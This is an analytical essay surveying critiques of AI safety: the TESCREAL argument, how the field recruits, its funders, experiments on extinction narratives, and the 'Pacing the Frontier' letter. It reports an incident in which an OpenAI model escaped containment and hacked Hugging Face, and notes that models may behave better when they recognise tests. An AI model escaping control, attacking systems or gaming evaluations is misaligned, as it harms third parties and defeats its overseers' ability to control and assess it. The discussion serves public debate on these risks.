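| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. They drew on writings by leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025) that has the same title as their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

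Gebru and Torres begin their history with Francis Galton, who wanted to improve the human "stock" by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Some twentieth-century eugenicists then wanted to go beyond perfecting humanity and transcend it. The word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, according to Globaia's summary of the paper for a general audience. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized it, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Genetic engineering then raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation, which Gebru and Torres call the second wave of eugenics. Modern transhumanism took shape in the late 1980s, and they trace the rest of the bundle through it.

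Critics then link these movements to AGI. Ben Goertzel, who wrote a cosmist manifesto, helped popularize the term "AGI" in a 2007 book. Gebru counts Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, as part of the bundle, and names Elon Musk and Peter Thiel among the company's early funders. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres extends the claim to all the leading AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, with getting "many of us interested in AGI".

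Longtermism gives believers a reason to put AGI above everything else. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future, against 1.3 billion who live in poverty today. If an action lowers the chance of extinction by just one part in 10<sup>48</sup>, the expected gain in lives is

$$10^{58} \times 10^{-48} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion, nearly eight times the number of people in poverty. On this reasoning almost any present harm looks small. Gebru adds that the doctrine suits billionaires, because it asks them to save humanity and doesn't ask them to give up their fortunes or treat their workers better.

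On DAIR's page about the paper, the two claim that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". They also say that companies use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm their products do. This claim connects the argument to alignment research, since a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organization while building AGI.

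### How much of the history holds

The early part of the history is sound. Huxley did promote both causes, and some philosophers who favour enhancement accept the name "liberal eugenics", meaning that parents, not governments, would make the choices. Torres replies that such a programme would restrict freedom in practice. But people with opposing politics took up eugenic ideas. Huxley co-wrote a 1935 book against Nazi racial science, and J.B.S. Haldane, another early enthusiast for remaking human biology, became a communist. A later movement's descent from eugenics therefore doesn't show which eugenic beliefs it kept.

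Some founders' path from transhumanism to AGI is documented, and Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is good evidence of it for OpenAI. But the ambition to build AGI dates back at least to the mid-1950s, when the researchers who named artificial intelligence hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Both the ambition and the fear arose without the organized movements of the 1980s and later, although those movements may explain why both attracted so much money and attention when they did.

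The evidence is weakest for the claim that discriminatory attitudes are widespread. Torres points to leading longtermists who approvingly cited Charles Murray, a writer notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Such statements are fair evidence about the people who made them and about what their colleagues tolerated. But finding out how common the attitudes are among thousands of members would take a survey, because a collection of the worst examples can't show that.

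Seth Lazar, who wrote the *Science* editorial on safety with Alondra Nelson, called the acronym "highly polemical" and said it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging.

### Testing a system with no defined use

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering claim that does not depend on the history of eugenics. They say that nobody can test a system for safety without knowing what it is for, so a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe.

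In an interview with The Markup, Gebru connects her proposal that datasets should come with datasheets to her experience as a circuit designer. A datasheet for an electronic component lists the temperatures and voltages at which it works, so an engineer knows what to test and when to choose another part. A chatbot sold for any task has no equivalent limits.

Basic statistics supports her. Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarize patients' notes, draws 10,000 notes at random from its records, and finds no dangerous errors in the summaries. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies

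$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05$$

which gives about 3 errors in 10,000. The calculation works only because the test notes resemble the ones the model will see. If the developer had tested the model on legal contracts, even a perfect score would have told the hospital very little. For a system with no defined use, there is no population of tasks from which to draw the sample.

But this does not show that general models are "inherently unsafe." The hospital in the example defined a use for a general model and tested it for that use, much as an engineer tests a general-purpose processor inside a particular machine. Developers can also test for some dangers that matter in nearly every use, as OpenAI did when it checked whether its agents went beyond their authorized targets. A narrow task does not make a system safe, either. Predictive policing, for example, has a well-defined purpose but still sends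 officers back to the same streets.

Many alignment researchers would accept that tests can't cover every situation. They want to train models whose good behaviour carries over to situations nobody anticipated, while Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems for defined tasks, with safety protocols for each. They disagree about whether a trained disposition can replace a specification. Nobody has yet shown that it can for very capable agents, and this is harder to show when a model can recognize tests, because it may behave better during them.

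### How the field recruits

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask how the AI safety field sustains itself. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its main ideas to effective altruism and the study of existential risk, then analyse four areas of its work: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

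They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape the future. Discussions there about doing the most good persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her major decisions is also influencing industry, universities, the press and governments.

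She has met the same assumptions at every stage, from people who found them persuasive at the stage before, and nobody has deceived or pressured her. The other practices can have a similar effect. Someone who enters a forecasting tournament on when AGI will arrive has to accept that the question makes sense, and the organizers of a prize decide which problem deserves an answer before anyone enters.

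Ahmed and colleagues' student is hypothetical, though they say her path closely resembles real ones. They also deliberately leave out other communities, so they can't show that this one is unusual. Economists also recruit undergraduates, share a reading list and judge one another's work. AI safety differs in how much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by people who don't share the author's premises.

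Insiders criticize the recruiting too. *Why field builders need more skin in the game*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that a person who recruits two others like herself has doubled her impact. If everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the research. A field that grows by recruiting similar people will also tend to reproduce its founders' backgrounds along with their concerns.

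Ahmed has since put more weight on urgency. *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, a Computer Says Maybe podcast on which she was a guest, presents the field as a community sustained by a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing, much of which comes from an American fear that China will build AGI first. This account fits companies that want to stay ahead better than it fits researchers who want everyone to stop, such as Yudkowsky, who supports an international treaty against the most dangerous AI development.

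### Who pays

Philanthropists helped the community grow quickly. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, to effective altruist and longtermist causes through a grant-maker, the Future Fund. Ahmed and colleagues say many of its grants enlarged these communities and their influence on how outsiders think about AI. The fund dissolved the same year, when FTX went bankrupt, but the community continued.

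Companies also benefited. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in the bundle, most of it from Bankman-Fried. FTX used this money to buy shares, so it was an investment rather than a grant. With Anthropic about to go public, its investors' views on the far future matter much less than they did. Torres nevertheless told Religion News Service in May 2026 that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company". That description may still fit its founders and early staff, who have more influence over Claude's values than most shareholders do.

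Public funding is more recent. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund, with £15 million in July 2025, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, invited applications in February 2025 for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. The two programmes are similar in size, although neither figure includes what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams.

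The British fund's backers include Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as the Canadian government's AI safety institute. A critic could say that the state has adopted the community's research programme and accepted money from the firms whose products it studies. A defender could reply that officials with no attachment to cosmism looked at the problem and thought it worth funding.

### A label for people who disagree

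The best-known reply to Gebru and Torres is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI is one of the technologies that matter most, and that our descendants should spread to the stars, even though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone and Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for deaths. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats share, such as the belief that citizens should choose their leaders by voting.

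Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in posthumans. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he has never met a cosmist.

This makes the label less useful for predicting what people will do. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen both count as TESCREALists, we can't tell from the label whether someone wants to stop AI or speed it up, which is the most important practical question. Gebru would say that the two camps are fundamentally alike, because both put AGI at the centre of history and draw attention away from ordinary harms. She may be right about attention, but a government deciding whether to allow a training run still has to choose between the two camps.

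Brennan also denies that the community acts on the arithmetic of 10<sup>58</sup> future people. Philosophers in these movements generally treat conclusions drawn from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon. The concern doesn't depend on longtermism. Even a 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, and Christiano's estimate for an irreversible catastrophe is much higher than 1 percent. As Brennan says, the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI might well cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of future generations.

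The essay is less fair when it turns to what Torres wants. Torres has called for people to slow or halt technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who need incubators. The question is reasonable for Torres, but it does not apply to Gebru, who asks for well-defined systems and better-paid data workers, since incubators do not depend on AGI. Brennan deals mainly with Torres, who has written more on the subject, and barely addresses the engineering claim.

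James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, criticize the TESCREAL account from the left, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. "Conspiracy" overstates it, since Gebru and Torres mostly describe affiliations that people announced openly. Hughes and Sennesh argue, more interestingly, that the left need not leave the future to billionaires. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discuss the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives. In *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective*, Hughes places his own movement between right-wing futurists and left-wing Luddites. The movement seeks both technological progress and international cooperation against existential risks.

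But Hughes's recollections also help the critics. In the published conversation *Left Transhumanism*, he recalls that when Peter Thiel's money began to reach the World Transhumanist Association, members started talking about seasteading, or founding settlements at sea outside the reach of governments. He had wanted treatments for ageing that everyone could get without flying to an offshore island. His account shows that transhumanists disagree deeply about politics and suggests that a rich donor can change which of their ideas get discussed.

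### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every intellectual ancestor, it doesn't follow that AI is safe or that alignment research is useless, because a belief can have a disreputable origin and be true. Galton also developed the idea of correlation, which researchers on every side of this argument use. If ancestry refuted a position, it would refute Gebru and Torres's too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about apocalyptic belief to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

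Origins matter more when people appeal to agreement. A government that can't assess an argument for itself may reasonably be impressed that 100 specialists accept it. But if they all came through the same reading groups and forums, their errors will tend to go together. For n people whose errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative is

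$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the errors of 100 forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their combined forecast is about as informative as that of two independent forecasters. The 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure, but Ahmed's study gives a reason to think it is well above zero among forecasters from this community. This discount doesn't apply to an experiment that outsiders can repeat.

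Critics' second answer is that origins can explain which questions researchers ask, even if the answers are correct. Bristow and colleagues report the charge that elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Researchers can do excellent work on the risks they fear and never consider the risks that worry other people.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure what safety research leaves out. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, or from about 35 a year to nearly 1,300. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11 percent mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

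To their credit, Silva and Oduro stated in advance what results would count against them. But they told the models to put each paper in a single category, and defined safety as work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse or loss of control, and ethics as work on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore fall under ethics almost automatically, so we can learn little from the absence of safety papers centred on race. It is more telling that, among 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in terms of safety. This suggests that researchers themselves rarely think of racial harm as a safety problem, whichever category they work in.

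Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simpler definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research. Under that definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers, and the field would look much broader with no change in the research itself. How a funder defines "safety" therefore strongly affects which work qualifies for its money.

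None of this shows that the movements' beliefs caused the gaps. Discrimination researchers already had their own conferences, so the split may partly be a sensible division of labour. That explanation fits less well with the lack of work on deskilling that Chalkidis and Søgaard found, because no other group at those conferences was studying it. But companies' commercial interests would explain this neglect at least as well as longtermism does.

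### Governments, universities and company staff

The TESCREAL account fits the people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic better than it fits the field in 2026. It can't easily explain why a civil servant in London, a doctoral student looking for a thesis topic, and an engineer who wants a chatbot to follow instructions all work on alignment. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this by saying that the ideologies drive the race to AGI even though many participants don't subscribe to them. This makes the claim more plausible but harder to test, because no number of unbelievers would count against it.

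A theory that treats every convert as further proof of the movement's influence ignores the possibility that some were persuaded by what AI systems can do. Gebru's explanation of Yoshua Bengio has this problem. Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern machine learning, was not part of the TESCREAL bundle and began to worry about extinction late. Gebru says that he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". Perhaps a friend of the movement persuaded him, but he may also have changed his mind after looking at what the new language models could do.

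Ahmed and colleagues have a better account of the newcomers. They argue that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. An official can then fund a research agenda without sharing the philosophy that produced it, because the advisers, the available papers and the qualified applicants all come from that community. If they are right, public programmes should fund much the same questions as the philanthropists did, and those questions should change as people enter the field by other routes. Government funding at least allows public debate about the questions, because a taxpayer can ask a minister why the Alignment Project pays for one kind of research and not another.

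## Talk of catastrophe, present harms and the inevitability of AI

A minister who funds alignment research will face the objection that the money should go towards addressing harms AI already causes. In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors made a similar argument about warnings of extinction, and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the question of extinction had recently reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament.

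Critics often combine three complaints about warnings of AI catastrophe: that they draw attention away from present harms, that they advertise the product by emphasizing its power, and that they make AGI seem inevitable. Any of these could be true without the others. A warning might help to sell chatbots without taking grants away from research on discrimination. A company can also make AGI seem inevitable by promising cures for disease, without mentioning extinction.

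### AlgorithmWatch's case against the arithmetic

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to how longtermists and effective altruists weigh those risks. If the sum includes an almost endless number of future lives, as in the calculation Torres criticizes, a violation of someone's rights will always be outweighed. Loi and colleagues conclude that research on present harms and research on future ones could inform each other in theory, but can't while one side reasons this way.

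Loi and colleagues add that these probabilities come from polls of experts, not from observed frequencies as they would for coin tosses. That is true, but an event that has never happened has no frequencies, and people still have to decide what to do about it. They make such a judgment themselves when they call another route to the collapse of civilization about as plausible as misaligned AI. On this route, human rights violations lead to democratic erosion, then to failed coordination, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. If each of these three links had a 50 percent chance of holding, the whole chain would have a one in eight chance. Loi and colleagues admit that it would take empirical research to show that longtermists neglect such routes out of bias.

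Their objection applies only to people who rely on this arithmetic. Brennan argued in reply to Gebru and Torres that many people who fear extinction expect it within decades, so concern for people alive today is reason enough to worry. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the conflict stems partly from differing estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI is, because these estimates also affect how urgent the problem looks and how readily each side trusts the other's good faith.

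### What people worry about after reading the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Apart from a control group, which read nothing, participants read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias, and a third only about AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be similar across groups.

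Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the estimated effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of estimating an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
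|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
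| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one result suggests that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The effect did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and participants rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The published figures for June imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so the headlines may have lowered the rating slightly, but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to cause it.

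This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that frightened readers forget about problems like biased hiring software. But reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for years. Because the researchers chose what everyone read, the experiment also can't show what happens when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of an investigation into a welfare algorithm.

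Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well in any case. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that such warnings have not produced sustained public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have a practical interest in which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer this answer.

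### Money and legislative time

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction influences institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. A person can worry more about present and future harms at the same time, but a fund with a fixed budget has to cut something to spend more on either. Similarly, if a parliamentary committee used to hold eight hearings a year on present harms and two on future ones, and now holds five on each, it has moved three hearings from present harms to future ones even if no voter's opinion has changed.

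AlgorithmWatch offers some evidence that it does. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. A fellowship it funded also placed a policy adviser, Max Katz, with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy through a year of "Insight Forums". This shows that the funder had access to an important senator, but not what the adviser told him or which subjects the forums dropped as a result.

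Large spending on one cause does not show that a given other cause would otherwise have received the money. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which recommends charities such as those that distribute malaria nets. The money Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than to research on discrimination.

Grants to the critics continued after extinction became news in the spring of 2023. The Ford Foundation had given Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, which raised the annual amount from about $333,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work that focused largely on present harms. The worst version of the critics' fear did not come true, though the grants might have been larger without the talk of extinction.

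Governments gave some attention to both catastrophic risks and present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers and one was about harm to society. The organizers had said that other international processes were better suited to problems such as bias. That division of labour would be reasonable if those processes got comparable attention from heads of government, but they rarely do.

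*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the House of Lords, which called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The paper adds that neither those who emphasize catastrophe nor those who emphasize nearer dangers pay enough attention to poorer countries. It mentions Kenya, which had political misinformation campaigns well before chatbots could be used to run them.

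### Warnings as advertising

Jessica Dai, in The Gradient, calls the argument about extinction "critihype", meaning criticism that repeats and amplifies a company's own claims about its product. On her account, warnings that AI might kill everyone also make it seem capable enough to make serious decisions, so people hand more of those decisions to it. Every extinction scenario she knows of requires a society that has already given algorithms power over policy, electricity or money, so she argues that the warnings help create the conditions for the disaster.

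She also thinks the size of the threat protects alignment research from criticism. If the alternative is extinction, even a misdirected effort seems better than none, and a problem that difficult seems best left to experts. Bristow and colleagues list further benefits to companies, including easier recruitment, more investment, and regulation that focuses on hypothetical systems instead of copyright or surveillance. They point out that academics with no commercial interest can unintentionally bring companies these benefits.

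Hoes and Gilardi's experiments support the first step in Dai's argument, because people who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it. This does not show that they would trust AI with a decision, since people may be impressed by AI's power and still refuse to rely on it. An experiment could test this by showing hospital managers either a warning of extinction or a neutral article about AI, and then asking which tasks they would let a model perform unsupervised.

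AlgorithmWatch argues that companies are comfortable talking about extinction because it never threatens their revenue. Profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Events in 2026 count against this, since a reputation for dangerous power evidently can cost a company sales. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release and split it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. But officials acted on what these models could do, and a vague warning about a future system would probably not have led to the same restrictions.

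### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Critics have long called the danger of uncontrolled AI speculative. In July 2026 they had to take into account that an internal OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the model had escaped from OpenAI and attacked another company, and that people don't seem to have full control over their AI systems.

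Mowshowitz had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but the attack led him to believe that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and solve some severe misalignment problems.

Alignment researchers, who had warned for years that a capable system might escape its developers' control, can fairly cite this incident as misbehaviour that has occurred. But a break-in doesn't by itself show that a model has aims of its own, because a badly specified task could also lead to one. Nor can we infer from it how likely extinction is. The incident shifts the argument from whether such behaviour happens to how much worse it would be in more capable systems.

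Critics can attribute the same attack to OpenAI's decisions. The company built a model that could break into another firm's systems, decided what it could access, and relied on containment that failed. The harm fell on Hugging Face, which had agreed to none of this. A critic like Winner would see this as an industrial accident and "the AI escaped" as a convenient way to describe it.

Dai's version of the argument fits the attack less well. She wrote that catastrophe requires people to give AI systems access to resources, whereas nobody gave OpenAI's model access to Hugging Face. Still, someone at OpenAI had decided how strong the containment had to be, so an inquiry would need to examine both the model's behaviour and OpenAI's management to explain the attack.

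The attack also shows the weakness of sorting harms into present and future ones. It was a break-in at a company, which is a matter for ordinary law, but people had mostly discussed the mechanism behind it in connection with superintelligence.

### Forecasts and destinies

Loi and colleagues accuse both optimists and pessimists of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed course whatever people choose. They quote Sam Altman's statement in January 2025 that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. Once people assume that AGI is coming, they ask how to align it instead of which AI systems they want. In a passage Dai quotes, OpenAI explained why it was building superintelligence, calling it "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Dai takes this to mean that someone is going to make a lot of money and it might as well be OpenAI, but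 the wording also fits AlgorithmWatch's complaint about determinism.

However, some of the people on AlgorithmWatch's list are only making forecasts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, for example, argue that several trends would have to stop for life to go on as usual. That claim may be wrong, but it leaves open whether someone should stop those trends. The position paper also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic determinist, but in the cited article he demands that governments shut down AI development, which he would have no reason to do if he thought AGI was truly inevitable.

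Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how company leaders make a forecast seem inevitable. He uses the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed to compare countries. It means a shared picture of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to bring about, and that institutions sustain by acting on it in public. South Korea's leaders, for instance, tied nuclear power to a picture of national development. Such a picture also implies who should be in charge, and once it is well established, people stop noticing that it was one option among several.

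Barkett argues that AI companies now produce these pictures too, without being answerable to voters. He closely reads two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which is about ten times longer. He finds four moves in both:

- **Self-exemption.** Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, and then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan and cure most mental illness.
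- **Making the outcome look natural.** Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and presents the Intelligence Age as next in line. He reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".
- **Acknowledging risks without changing course.** Altman raises the loss of jobs, then remarks that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
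- **Seeming indispensable.** Neither leader discusses revenue or competitors, but both describe a future that people can reach only with the kind of system their companies build.

Barkett's reading of Altman is persuasive, because Altman's sequence of Ages leaves out everyone who made a choice. The same approach works less well for Amodei. Barkett says that a sincere qualification would narrow the claims that follow it. Amodei's essay lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the slowness of physical experiments, and they do narrow his claims somewhat, since his main prediction is that biology will speed up tenfold rather than a thousandfold. Barkett grants that this is a real analytical effort but still counts it as a way of making optimism sound calculated. On that approach, it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that would not have counted against him.

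Two essays are also a small sample, and Barkett acknowledges the limits of his study. He has no comparison with a company in a similar position whose leader writes differently, he doesn't study whether the essays convinced readers, and he accepts that imitation or shared commercial interests may explain part of the resemblance. The essays support the charge that companies present AGI as inevitable. But because both are mainly about benefits, they provide little evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe also present it that way.

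### AGI as a goal

People who treat AGI as a destination ought to be able to say what it is. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, compare definitions and find that each contains a judgment about what matters. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which leaves out unpaid work such as caring for a parent. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed one in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A program could make the $1 million on the stock market and still fail Wozniak's test, so whether AGI has arrived depends partly on which abilities one values.

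The later paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should give up the goal altogether. It says the term "AGI" makes people think they agree when they don't, and makes a political choice look technical. The term also lets researchers put off decisions, which the paper calls "generality debt". A team that promises a system for everything never has to say which tasks it should do well, or for whom, and someone has to settle those questions later, when that is harder. The paper recommends many specific goals, chosen with help from people in more disciplines and communities.

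This is good advice for anyone designing an experiment, but the vagueness of "AGI" may not weaken the case for worrying about powerful systems. The model that attacked Hugging Face did not have to meet anyone's definition of AGI to cause damage. Alignment researchers could drop the term and name the particular abilities that worry them, such as breaking into computers or avoiding supervision. Companies would find it harder to give up, because a list of abilities might not attract investors and recruits as "AGI" does.

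### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, 28 July. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They said each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for setting the pace of AI development.

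The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, although CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a request to slow down. Mowshowitz says the letter's wording allowed people to sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. He says the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed.

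OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which counts against the claim that these companies always present AI's progress as beyond human control. Yet OpenAI kept developing AI and, according to its own announcements, launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. The letter contained no promises, so OpenAI broke none, and endorsing it required very little of either company.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the gap between words and conduct by the fact that no laboratory can afford to stop alone. The details of the dilemma matter here. Suppose a laboratory gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever the rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, it should slow down when

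$$4p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In this case, saying that a race is inevitable can make it happen. If everyone says that nobody will stop, p falls below one half, both laboratories race, and the prediction appears correct. A reliable way to check on the rival could be enough to change the outcome. In a true prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the best choice even for a laboratory that is certain its rival will slow down, so inspections alone would achieve nothing and governments would have to impose penalties. The signatories ask for both "technical and governance tools", which covers either case, but a company that supports inspections and opposes penalties is counting on the first, easier case.

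They also overstate how powerless everyone is. The American government had already held back models from both companies that summer, and OpenAI's later pauses in training showed that one company can stop temporarily on its own. But nobody had a way to slow development everywhere at once, including inside companies and in China.

The letter's signatories treat the speed of AI development as a choice, but not whether to build the systems at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it implies that AI is a good thing that needs some extra care. Barkett could have made the same complaint for different reasons. Mowshowitz thinks Soares is too harsh, and that a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

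### Working on present and future harms together

Hoes and Gilardi think people don't have to choose between discussing catastrophe and discussing present harms. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Gilardi says the public needs to understand both present and potential future challenges. Bristow and colleagues add that people on both sides already support many of the same policies and fear that mistakes built into AI now will be hard to undo.

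Bristow and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers and their critics each publicly concede what the other side has got right. Some critics would find it easier to cooperate if alignment researchers admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Critics could in turn admit that not every recent advance is hype. Bristow and colleagues also want the two sides to agree in advance on tests of disputed claims. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could have been such tests if both sides had helped to design them.

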